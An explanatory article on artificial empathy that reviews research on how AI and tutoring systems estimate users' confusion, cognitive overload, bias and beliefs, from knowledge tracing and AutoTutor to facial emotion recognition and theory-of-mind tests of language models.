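# Artificial empathy: can AI systems model users' cognitive states and adapt how they communicate?

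## What does it mean for an AI system to model a person's state of mind?

Artificial empathy is the ability of an AI system to infer a person's internal state and respond in a way that fits it. Many authors use the term only for emotions, and their standard example is a companion robot that recognises sadness in a face and answers gently. But a person who asks a chatbot for help also has a cognitive state, which includes whether they followed the last answer, whether they can take in more detail, and whether their reasoning is sound. Current chatbots are built on language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict and produce text. In a typed conversation, these systems have little evidence of the user's state besides the user's words.

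Suppose a user choosing between a monthly pension and a single payment writes: "I've read this three times. Everyone at work is taking the lump sum. Should I just do that?" The user may be confused. Perhaps they believe that the monthly pension stops when the original pot runs out, and cannot reconcile this with the words "for life" in the leaflet. A good reply finds and corrects that misunderstanding. Or the user may be overloaded, having followed every paragraph but lost track of the dozen figures in it. More explanation would make this worse, so a good reply reduces the choice to one comparison and leaves tax for later. Or the user may understand the leaflet but be giving too much weight to what colleagues chose. A useful reply then points out that colleagues have different savings, health and families, and asks what the user would pick if nobody else had decided yet.

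A system's user model is its stored or implicit picture of who the user is, what they know and what state they are in. It includes the system's estimate of which of these people is writing.

### One word for several processes

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks, knows or feels without having to share the feeling, such as recognising that a pension leaflet has overloaded someone. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Expressed empathy is words or behaviour that convey care or understanding, regardless of what produces them. A chatbot could open with "That sounds stressful" and still misjudge what the user needs, or give exactly the comparison the user needs in a flat tone.

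Researchers do not keep to these meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a strict definition by de Vignemont and Singer, which requires the empathiser to have a feeling that matches the other person's, to have it because they observed that person's state, and to know that this is its source. A system without feelings cannot meet this definition. It could meet the one in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate a response that suits the perceived state. Readers applying the definitions in these two papers, which appeared in the same month, could therefore disagree about whether a chatbot is empathic while agreeing about everything it does.

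Definitions of artificial empathy vary just as widely. The narrow ones require a system to detect emotions and simulate empathy in reply. The broadest include predicting any internal state, whether cognitive, emotional or physical, and even how a person will react to an advertisement. They don't require the system to reply to that person.

The psychologist Mark Davis, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, complains that everybody comes up with a definition of empathy and nobody agrees. Davis and his co-authors describe two resulting errors. In the "jingle fallacy", people assume that two things are the same because they share a name, as when emotional contagion and perspective taking are both called "empathy". In the "jangle fallacy", people give different names to essentially the same thing. They propose naming the narrower process in every research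 claim, whether perspective taking, vicarious affect (catching a similar emotion) or compassion.

Reviews of the psychological literature have found that nearly half of studies measured empathy with a scale that did not quite match their own definition. Differences in definition also matter for software. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues adapted empathy models to tasks with different theoretical groundings and found that the differences significantly affected performance.

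Reader ratings show how easily these meanings can be confused. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) measured cognitive empathy by asking readers of relationship advice whether "the author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". Text from the language model GPT-4 scored higher than human text, but the ratings record readers' impressions of the writing. The study did not check the author's reading against the state of a real advisee, so in the terms above the score measures expressed empathy.

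*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) cites evidence that a person can represent another's state accurately without the feeling that normally goes with it. The evidence comes from people whose emotional responses are blunted, and the paper notes that a language model has no comparable emotional machinery, so the comparison cannot establish what the model is doing. The evidence does remove, in principle, the objection that accurate inference requires feeling. A chatbot has no direct access to the user's mind, but neither does a friend, whose own mood often distorts their reading of it.

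### From signal to reply

A system that adapts to a person works in a loop: it picks up signals, estimates the person's state, chooses a response, and treats what the person does next as feedback on the estimate. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy in models that handle both sound and text, describes the middle of this loop as inferring the user's intention, interpreting the underlying concern and adapting the response. Its appendix distinguishes this from following instructions, where the user has stated the goal outright. In one of its examples, the text is about going to a store in person, the audio contains a cue about people over a certain age, and the fitting response offers special accessibility support. Such inference is fragile, since many older customers don't need this support and some would resent the assumption.

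Each step can fail differently. Signals may be missing or ambiguous. For example, a furrowed brow often accompanies confusion, but it doesn't show in typed text, and a long pause may mean that the person is thinking hard or that a phone call interrupted them.

An AI system may label a user's state differently on different days, even when given the same conversation. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) treats this as a problem of psychological measurement and proposes a framework for checking how reliably language models classify users' states. Its measures of "cognitive style" include sentence length and readability. Reliability is necessary but doesn't make the labels accurate. A system could consistently label everyone who writes short sentences a beginner and be wrong about most of them.

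A system can estimate a person's state of mind correctly and still respond poorly. For example, it may detect that a user is overloaded and reply with a long, kind, carefully structured message that adds to the overload.

Feedback is misleading when users are polite or like a reply for the wrong reason. The pension saver who wants to follow colleagues, for example, will probably thank a chatbot that says yes. Errors also reinforce themselves, because each reply shapes the user's next message. A user who receives very simple steps may ask only about those steps, and so seem to confirm that they needed them.

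### Confusion, overload and bias

Confusion is the state of a person who has noticed that something does not make sense and has not yet resolved it. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, trace it to new information that conflicts with what a person already knows or that the person cannot fit into their existing understanding. They induced it in several experiments. In one, people studied an illustrated text about a device such as a doorbell, and they reported more confusion when they then had to diagnose a breakdown ("a short ding and then no sound") than when they only had to understand the text. In others, two animated characters contradicted each other about the merits of a scientific study, and the learner had to say who was right.

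Novelty alone does not confuse people. D'Mello and Graesser describe an experiment in which unfamiliar poems interested readers who received the necessary background but confused readers who didn't. Researchers still dispute whether confusion is an emotion, a "knowledge emotion" or a feeling that is not quite an emotion, which is a reason not to separate cognitive and emotional states too sharply.

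Overload has a more developed theory behind it. Cognitive load is the demand a task or message places on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and combine what they are thinking about. Overload is demand beyond that limit. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) write in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* that the limit applies to new material. It effectively disappears for material stored in long-term memory, which a person can recall as a single element. In their example, a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" at once, while a person learning to read English must assemble it from many interacting squiggles.

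The theory divides load by its source:

- Intrinsic load comes from the number of elements that a person must relate to one another, and so depends on both the material and the person's knowledge. It falls only if the content changes or the person learns more.
- Extraneous load comes from how somebody has presented the material and what they make the reader do with it. Better presentation lowers it.

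For the pension saver, the trade-off between a secure income and ready cash is intrinsic load, while having to match a table on one page with footnotes on another is extraneous load. A chatbot can remove the extraneous load without losing any content, but it can reduce the intrinsic load only by leaving something out or by teaching in stages. As Sweller and colleagues acknowledge, many of the theory's early experiments did not compare load directly. Researchers predicted that a technique would help and counted better learning as support for the theory. Those results are decent evidence about teaching methods, but weaker evidence about what was happening in working memory.

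Cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound reasoning. For example, a patient might accept an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate but refuse the same operation described as having a 10 per cent death rate. Confused people have noticed a problem, and overloaded people usually feel the strain, but people can reason in a biased way without noticing anything wrong. To detect bias, a system also needs a standard of good reasoning, which is often debatable. Following colleagues' choice of pension is poor reasoning if they all copied one another, but fairly good reasoning if one of them is a pensions lawyer.

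### Why the same help can hinder

Load depends on what a person already knows, so no explanation is simple or difficult in itself. Help that novices need can hinder people who know more, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a study in which people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without line-by-line modern translation and notes. Novices learned better with the notes, but Shakespeare experts learned better without them. Experts who had the notes reported higher load because they could not help checking the explanations against their own reading.

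The effect extends beyond Shakespeare. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.505), while those with more knowledge did better with less support, by slightly less (d = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. These are averages over taught material, so they don't show when a particular chatbot user stops benefiting from definitions, but they do make explaining everything "to be safe" a poor default.

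Expertise also usually lasts longer than confusion or overload. One sentence may clear up a user's confusion, but their knowledge of pensions will still be there next week. A system can reasonably store an estimate of a fairly stable trait such as expertise, but it has to keep revising its estimate of a passing state. If a tired specialist sends a clumsy message and the system mistakes their tiredness for inexperience, it may over-explain for months.

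Even a trait such as expertise can change. The Chartered College of Teaching stresses that the research concerns narrow, task-specific knowledge, which grows as people learn. In a study of students writing learning journals, those whose prompts were phased out as their performance improved did better than those who kept the prompts throughout. Bias can be both a trait and a state, since a person may have a lasting tendency to follow the crowd without doing so in a particular decision.

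### Asking instead of inferring

A system could avoid much of this guesswork by asking. For workload, the usual instrument is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in during a task or just after it. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, explains how the original version combines them. Before the study, each participant goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from zero to five, becomes its weight *w*. With *r* as the rating on each scale from 0 to 100, the overall score is:

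overall workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

If someone picks mental demand all five times and rates it 80, that scale adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to their overall score. Many researchers skip the weights and just add or average the ratings. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found the simpler one more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and concluded that either version seemed acceptable.

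The questionnaire works best for comparing conditions. Hart knew of no useful "redline", a score above which workload becomes too high, so a score of 70 does not show that a chatbot's user is overloaded. A rise from 40 to 70 after a change of format would suggest that the new format increased the user's workload. Hart also warned that a demanding task can affect the ratings of the next one. Good performance cannot replace the rating, because people sometimes do well only by putting in an unacceptable amount of effort.

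In conversation, an AI system can learn about a person's state of mind with less effort by asking a question such as "Which part is unclear?" This works well for confusion, which the person has by definition noticed, but badly for bias, because few people can report an error they do not see. Questions also take effort to answer. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 54 people solved mysteries with the help of a chatbot. In one condition, it politely restated each request, summarised the file it had just shown and kept inviting the user to take the next step. People rated the workload significantly higher than with a plainer chatbot, although these habits are common in current systems and seem considerate.

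Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict the ratings without asking people. Across three tasks and 162 people, the model did best when it played a human user and carried out the task first. Its scores in the chatbot task correlated with the human ones at 0.834, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. That figure compares group averages across all six scales, so it does not show that the model could judge an individual user's state of mind. Some of the correlation may reflect easy predictions, such as that computer tasks take little physical effort. The model also misjudged the source of the load. People found a badly laid-out version of a shopping website more taxing than one with a more complex task, but the model rated the complex task as more taxing. A chatbot that made the same mistake would cut content when it should fix the layout.

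## How did computers estimate confusion and overload before language models?

Before language models, computers could make little sense of what people wrote, so researchers looked for evidence that was easier to process, such as right and wrong answers, posture, facial movements, pupils and heartbeats. Designers of tutoring software wanted to know whether a student had understood, and engineers wanted to know whether pilots and other operators were close to overload. The part of this work that deals with emotions and related states is called affective computing, after a 1997 book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard.

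### Tracing knowledge through right and wrong answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates how likely it is that a student has mastered a skill, such as adding fractions, and revises the estimate after every answer. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced it in the mid-1990s. Tutoring programs use the estimate to decide when a student is ready for the next skill or set of problems, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains. The method assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and infers which from the student's answers. Answers are imperfect evidence because students who know a skill sometimes slip and students who don't sometimes guess correctly.

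Each skill has four parameters:

- Prior mastery is the probability that the student knew the skill before practising it.
- Slip (*s*) is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has mastered the skill.
- Guess (*g*) is the probability of a correct answer from a student who hasn't.
- Learning (*t*) is the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at a practice opportunity.

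*Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) sets out the update in three equations. Let *p* be the current estimate of mastery, which starts at the prior. The program first uses the answer to get a revised estimate, *p*′:

after a correct answer: *p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer: *p*′ = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

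It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the attempt:

new estimate = *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*

Suppose prior mastery is 0.40, slip 0.10, guess 0.20 and learning 0.10. Of 100 students, 40 know the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly while 4 slip. The other 60 don't know it, and 12 of them guess correctly while 48 get it wrong. Students who know the skill give 36 of the 48 correct answers, so a correct answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.75. The learning step then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, raising the estimate to 0.775. Students who know the skill give only 4 of the 52 wrong answers, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.08, and the learning step then raises it to about 0.17.

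A second correct answer in a row would raise the estimate from 0.775 to about 0.945. Many tutors have required 0.95 before moving on, so the student would get at least one more problem. The order of the answers also matters. The estimate ends at about 0.53 after a wrong answer followed by a correct one, but at about 0.37 after the reverse. The learning step causes this difference, because a student who answers correctly after a mistake may have learned the skill in between.

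The method is easy to inspect, but it simplifies a lot. *Learning meets Assessment* notes that the standard version has no parameters for individual students or questions, so a careful student and a careless one get the same slip rate. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) points out that the standard model also assumes students never lose a skill they have learned. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) criticises the assumption that mastering one skill has no bearing on any other. A student who has just learned to find common denominators is surely more likely to manage adding fractions, but the standard model still starts its estimate for adding fractions from the prior.

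Later methods relaxed these assumptions. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to discover relations between skills from students' records. However, a teacher cannot read the network's internal state as easily as four probabilities. The older method is still in use, and its basic rule for revising the estimate after an answer has not changed in three decades. *StanBKT* (2026) presents better ways to estimate the method's parameters, using a model that includes a probability of forgetting. If that probability were 0.05 in the example above, the first correct answer would leave the estimate at about 0.74 instead of 0.775.

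None of these versions estimates confusion, because students can be wrong without feeling confused, or right without understanding why. Students' emotions also don't closely track how difficult the material is for them. *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge* applied automated detectors of students' knowledge and emotional states to a large set of tutoring records. Boredom was more common on material that students knew poorly, although a well-known theory predicts boredom when work is too easy for a person's skill. Frustration was common on both very difficult and very easy material. A tutoring system would need other evidence to estimate these states.

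### AutoTutor and its emotional version

AutoTutor was an attempt to get that evidence from conversation and from the student's body. Arthur Graesser, Sidney D'Mello and their colleagues at the University of Memphis developed it to teach physics, computer literacy and critical thinking. An animated character asked a hard question, such as how a computer loads its operating system when it starts up. Students usually typed between one word and two sentences, too little for a full answer. The program compared their words with a prewritten answer, then gave hints, asked for a missing word or corrected a misconception. One question could take about 100 turns.

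The researchers then studied what students felt during these sessions. Averaged over five studies, students were engaged in 24 per cent of observations, bored in 18 per cent, confused in 17 per cent and frustrated in 13 per cent. Delight and surprise were rare. These findings mattered for the design because much emotion research had focused on six "basic" emotions, including fear and disgust, that seldom arise when students are learning about computer memory.

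The affect-sensitive version, which the team tested around 2010, looked for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration in the conversation, body movements and facial features. Each type of signal produced its own diagnosis. The program gave more weight to signals that had been accurate for that emotion in earlier tests, let related diagnoses such as confusion and frustration strengthen each other, and chose the diagnosis with the highest total. It picked the right state out of four about half the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

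The program then chose the character's response based on its diagnosis of the student's state, its confidence in that diagnosis, the student's previous state and ability, and the quality of the last answer. If it detected confusion, the character might say "Some of this material can be confusing" and encourage the student to keep going. If it detected boredom, the character might admit that the topic was dull. The designers made sure that these remarks always blamed the material or the tutor and not the student, and they matched the character's face and voice to the words.

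The hints did not depend on the emotional diagnosis. A student whom the program classed as confused got more sympathy but the same teaching as from the ordinary tutor. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding expressed empathy to a system that already estimated knowledge.

*I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, reviews this experiment along with several others. The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to the ordinary tutor or the affect-sensitive one for two 30-minute sessions on computer literacy. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each learner achieved, so a rise from 40 to 70 per cent on the test counted as half. Among learners with little prior knowledge, those with the affect-sensitive tutor improved more in the second session, by 0.713 standard deviations, but not in the first. They also did better on related topics that the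 tutor had not covered. Learners with more prior knowledge did not benefit from the affect-sensitive tutor in either session, and in the first they learned less than those with the ordinary tutor.

Graesser told Education Week (2009), "You don't want a tutor to get emotional too quick." The pattern resembles the expertise reversal effect, with sympathy in place of explanation. But the encouraging figure comes from half of the learners in one of two sessions, or roughly 20 people with each tutor. The experiment also cannot show that detecting emotions caused the benefit, because no group heard the same sympathetic remarks at random moments.

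A spoken physics tutor called UNC-ITSPOKE was tested with a better control. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman designed it to respond to students who gave a correct answer but sounded unsure, which knowledge tracing would count as correct. The program estimated uncertainty from the sound of the voice, the words and the course of the dialogue, and responded with extra questions or explanation. Of three groups in an experiment with 72 learners, one got this extra teaching when the program detected uncertainty, another got it at random points, and the third didn't get it. The first group learned slightly more than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant. D'Mello and colleagues report that the biggest problem was errors in detecting uncertainty, which gave the program fewer chances to adapt.

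AutoTutor's developers had to anticipate students' answers to each question. A tutor built on a language model can respond to answers that nobody anticipated, but that doesn't necessarily mean its adjustments help students learn.

### When confusion helps

AutoTutor treated confusion as a negative state that the student needed help to overcome. Some of AutoTutor's researchers also suspected that confusion could be useful, because a person who runs into a contradiction has a reason to stop and think.

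They tested this with the contradicting animated characters described earlier, who played a tutor and a fellow student in an educational game about scientific method. The researchers looked for confusion in students' own reports and in wrong or uncertain answers after each contradiction. In some cases, the student then received a short text that could help resolve the contradiction.

In two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, the contradictions increased confusion. Students who became confused scored substantially higher on a later multiple-choice test and on questions that required applying the ideas to new cases, while the contradictions had no effect on learning for students who weren't confused by them. The researchers controlled who met a contradiction but not who became confused by it. The confused students may have been the ones who were paying attention, and that attention may explain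 part of their advantage.

Still, the result fits the researchers' explanation that learning comes from the effort to resolve confusion, not from the confusion itself. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) states that the confusion must be appropriately induced, regulated and resolved. D'Mello and colleagues specify that it must concern the material itself, not something like a badly labelled button. The student must work to resolve it and be capable of doing so, and the tutor must help when needed. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, likewise describes confusion as an opportunity that leads to knowledge only if learners make an effort. Confusion probably does little if it ends at once, and it may do harm if it is never resolved.

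A system therefore cannot choose a response just by detecting confusion. AutoTutor's designers suggested that a tutor might let successful learners work through their confusion on their own, and guide those with less knowledge step by step. The person's purpose also matters. Removing confusion as fast as possible will help somebody who has to choose a pension by Friday, but it may deprive a statistics student of what they would learn by puzzling over a paradox for ten minutes.

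### Measuring workload from the body

Research on overload relied more on sensors. When a person is thinking hard, their pupils widen slightly and the intervals between their heartbeats tend to become more regular. Electrodes on the scalp often show slow brain rhythms strengthening at the front of the head during demanding work, and somewhat faster ones weakening towards the back. These signals are appealing because, unlike a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, they are continuous and don't interrupt the task. They might also reveal strain before a person starts making mistakes.

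Each of these signals can also change for reasons other than mental effort. Pupils respond far more strongly to light than to thought, and heart rate changes when someone stands up or is frightened. During the same task, one person may show a marked change in brain activity and another in heart rate, so a threshold that suits one operator may fail for the next. Different measures also respond to different kinds of demand. Researchers have therefore combined several measures, which makes the estimate more reliable but requires more equipment.

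Eye trackers can also record where a person is looking. D'Mello and colleagues describe GazeTutor, a biology tutor that used a commercial eye tracker to detect when students had stopped paying attention. It told them to look back at the tutor or the diagram, and repeated what they had missed. In a study, 48 learners each used the tutor with and without this feature, and they did better with it on questions that needed deeper reasoning. Students with high scholastic aptitude gained most, while those with low aptitude did somewhat worse. The study does not establish why, but some students may look away because they are already overloaded, and a reprimand followed by a repeat would give them more to deal with.

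In safety-critical work, a machine can respond to a person's overload by taking over part of the job, which engineers call adaptive automation. In one experiment from the late 2000s, people supervised several uncrewed military vehicles at once and had to notice changes on a display. When a person's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold, automation took over some of the work. The researchers compared this with fully manual work and with static automation, which did not depend on the person's performance.

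With either kind of automation, people noticed more changes, understood the situation better and reported a lower workload than when they worked manually. Compared with static automation, adaptive automation helped people notice more changes and lowered their reported workload further, but it did not clearly improve their understanding of the situation. The experiment needed the static condition because a comparison with manual work alone could not have shown whether the benefits came from adaptation or from automation in general.

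In this experiment, performance, rather than a signal from the body, triggered the help, so it came only after accuracy had dropped. This trigger would also miss an operator who kept performing well through exhausting effort, a case Hart warned about in connection with workload ratings. Sensors could in principle detect that effort, but only in people who agree to wear them or sit in front of them. In 2026 work by Kuo and colleagues, a language model predicted workload by doing the task itself, which requires no sensor but does not measure the individual person.

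### Do faces reveal what people feel?

Cameras are cheaper and less intrusive than electrodes, and by the late 2010s several technology companies were selling software that they claimed could recognise emotions from faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the scientific basis for these claims in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found it weak. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise because these are the most studied, but argued that their conclusions apply to other emotions too.

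Their case has three parts. People often feel an emotion without making the face that supposedly goes with it, so expressions are not a reliable sign of emotion. Nor are they specific, since the same face can accompany different emotions or none. A scowl may mean anger, confusion or concentration. And the findings do not generalise well across cultures and situations. People do scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but the link is far too weak for judging an individual.

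Much of the earlier evidence for universal expressions came from studies that asked people to match posed photographs to a short list of emotion words. Barrett and colleagues argue that this method inflates agreement, because somebody who thinks a face looks puzzled cannot say so if "puzzled" is not on the list. When researchers let people answer freely, agreement drops. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called a scowling face angry 65 per cent of the time, but often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear.

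Suppose a tutoring system uses a camera to monitor students who are confused 17 per cent of the time, as in the AutoTutor studies, and who furrow their brows in 60 per cent of confused moments and 20 per cent of others. (The last two figures are invented.) In 1,000 moments, the camera would record 102 furrowed brows from confused students and 166 from students who were not confused, so a furrowed brow would mean confusion only 38 per cent of the time. That is more than double the original 17 per cent, so the signal is informative, but a system that offered help at every furrowed brow would usually interrupt a student who was not confused.

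Barrett and colleagues recommend combining facial movements with many other measures, including posture, voice and the situation, and studying how each individual varies over time. AutoTutor already combined facial features with the conversation and body movements, so their objection applies less to its design than to software that uses the face alone. Barrett and colleagues also advise readers to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement" in studies of emotion perception, because researchers cannot directly observe what a person feels. The same caution applies to figures such as AutoTutor's 50 per cent, since this field usually checks a system's estimates against what learners or observers reported.

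*Mapping the Passions*, a reply in the same journal, agrees that half a century of research has relied too heavily on six emotions and their stereotyped faces, but proposes mapping emotional experience and expression along many more dimensions. On this view, the old categories failed because they were too crude, so their failure does not show that expressions carry little information. Later work on the website of Hume AI, a company that sells tools for analysing speech, describes emotions as blends of more than 20 kinds and uses machine learning to study what facial expressions convey in six countries. The reply's first author, Alan Cowen, is the company's chief scientist, according to his essay *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*. He therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, although that does not make the data wrong.

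Further research also supports Barrett's view. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* reports a study of photographs in which actors portrayed emotions. The actors made different faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably correspond to the same emotion. Because the emotions were acted, the study provides little evidence about spontaneous expression, but if each emotion had one recognisable face, actors especially should have produced it.

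A richer map of expressions could help a system tell confusion from anger, but the system would still need context, because a student frowning at a fraction may make exactly the same face as one frowning at a noisy neighbour. Such detectors have also become harder to use in schools, where researchers most wanted to use them. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned most systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or bodies in schools and workplaces.

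## Do language models represent what another person knows and believes?

A tutoring program that uses knowledge tracing stores its estimate of what a student knows as a probability, which a teacher can look up. A language model has no such entry for its user. If it represents what the user knows, that representation formed as a by-product of learning to predict text and lies somewhere among billions of numbers. Researchers have looked for it by asking models what people in stories know and will do, and by examining what a model computes while it processes a conversation.

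### The false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested it in children with stories such as one in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Very young children tend to say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children say the basket, which shows that they can distinguish Sally's belief from the facts. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could answer correctly from their own knowledge, without considering what Sally believes.

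The confused pension saver described earlier poses the same problem. A chatbot has to keep its correct information about pensions separate from what the saver believes, or its explanation may skip the point the saver needs explained.

Language models began to pass such tests in the early 2020s. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write 40 new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outdid them on irony and other non-literal language.

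Tomer Ullman had meanwhile shown that small changes to a story could undo such successes. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman altered the story to remove the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often answered the altered one as if the person still held the false belief, apparently because it had learned how these stories usually go.

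The best models have since passed the standard version consistently. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for a subtler error, the curse of knowledge, in which people who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias and consistently gave a probability of about 100 per cent to the container that matched the character's belief. The older GPT-4o gave that container 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others.

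### Recognising a belief and using it

A chatbot has to take its user's beliefs into account when it chooses an explanation or predicts what the user will do next, but it seldom has to state them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these abilities separately, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The model must then say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might hint that somebody's knowledge matters.

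Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran this test on three fairly small models in October 2026. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B was right about the character's awareness 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Random guessing between the two options would have scored 50 per cent, so the model was making a systematic error. It usually chose what Mary would do if she knew about the mould. Part of the error may come from expectations about stories, since mentioning mould in a two-sentence story leads readers to expect that somebody will find it.

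Saxena and colleagues asked whether a model mispredicts a character's behaviour because it lacks some of the reasoning it needs or because it fails to apply knowledge it has. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its correct predictions from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent, and adding brief training on a related question raised them to 69.7 per cent. The effect of the reminder favours the second explanation for many of the errors, though not all. Showing the model an answered example raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. On another test, in which characters' states change over time and each question has seven or eight options, the three models scored only 42.2, 22.0 and 14.5 per cent even when given a table of the correct states.

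Gu and colleagues had already found that a specific reminder works better than a general instruction to think. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, correctly predicted a character's behaviour 67.0 per cent of the time. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 77.2 per cent, and reminding it of its own answer about the character's awareness raised it to 96.9 per cent. One of their examples shows why general reasoning can fail. Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

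A chatbot that made this mistake could correctly say, if asked, that the user has not understood that the pension lasts for life, and still write a reply that assumes the user knows this. The effect of reminders suggests that having the system write down its estimate of the user's state before it drafts the reply could help, but only if the estimate is right.

### How the leading models compare

Saxena and colleagues tested only models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and they leave open whether larger models have the same gap. At least one larger model, GPT-5, has it on SimpleToM. In a later version of the paper by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 98.5 per cent on awareness, 64.4 per cent on behaviour and 40.0 per cent on whether the behaviour was reasonable. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did better on the last two questions, with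 73.8 and 65.8 per cent. Those tests did not include the leading models of 2026, and newer tests show better results for some of them.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a game instead of questions. Two players, each given a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In an invented example, a chef and a gardener see "knife", "spade", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "herb", which relates to both professions. If only the chef knows both professions, the chef should pick "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and pick the neutral word, "time".

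Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, made the sensible choice nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models succeeded only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other player didn't know. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in the third situation unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also generated the scenarios, which may have made the shared word easier for it to find. Still, its difficulty in the third situation matters for chatbots, which often start a conversation knowing almost nothing about the user and must account for the fact that the user can't see their inferences.

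*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on transcripts of counselling, emotional support and persuasion between people. Most of the models chose the right description of a speaker's beliefs, emotions or other mental states at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then hid the conversation, gave the models only a description of the speaker's mental state, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Most models scored near or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83 per cent.

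That second task exaggerates the difficulty for a chatbot, which can normally see the conversation. Yadav and colleagues deliberately withheld the conversation because models could otherwise pick a continuation by matching the topic, and scores did rise as they restored the context. They also told models to answer without writing out their reasoning, although models that reason internally, such as Gemini 3 Pro, could still do so. Their evidence that the task is solvable is limited, because the expert who answered every question correctly was tested on only 20.

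*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give a character a particular belief by moving people and objects between rooms. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, which allows a direct comparison between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them. On 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Opus 4.1 answered the questions correctly in 356 but carried out the plan in only 160. GPT-5 answered correctly in 338 and carried out the plan in 350, so it had no overall gap. But it often succeeded at only one of the two, the questions in 62 tasks and the plan in 74, so whether it answered correctly was a poor guide to whether it could carry out the plan.

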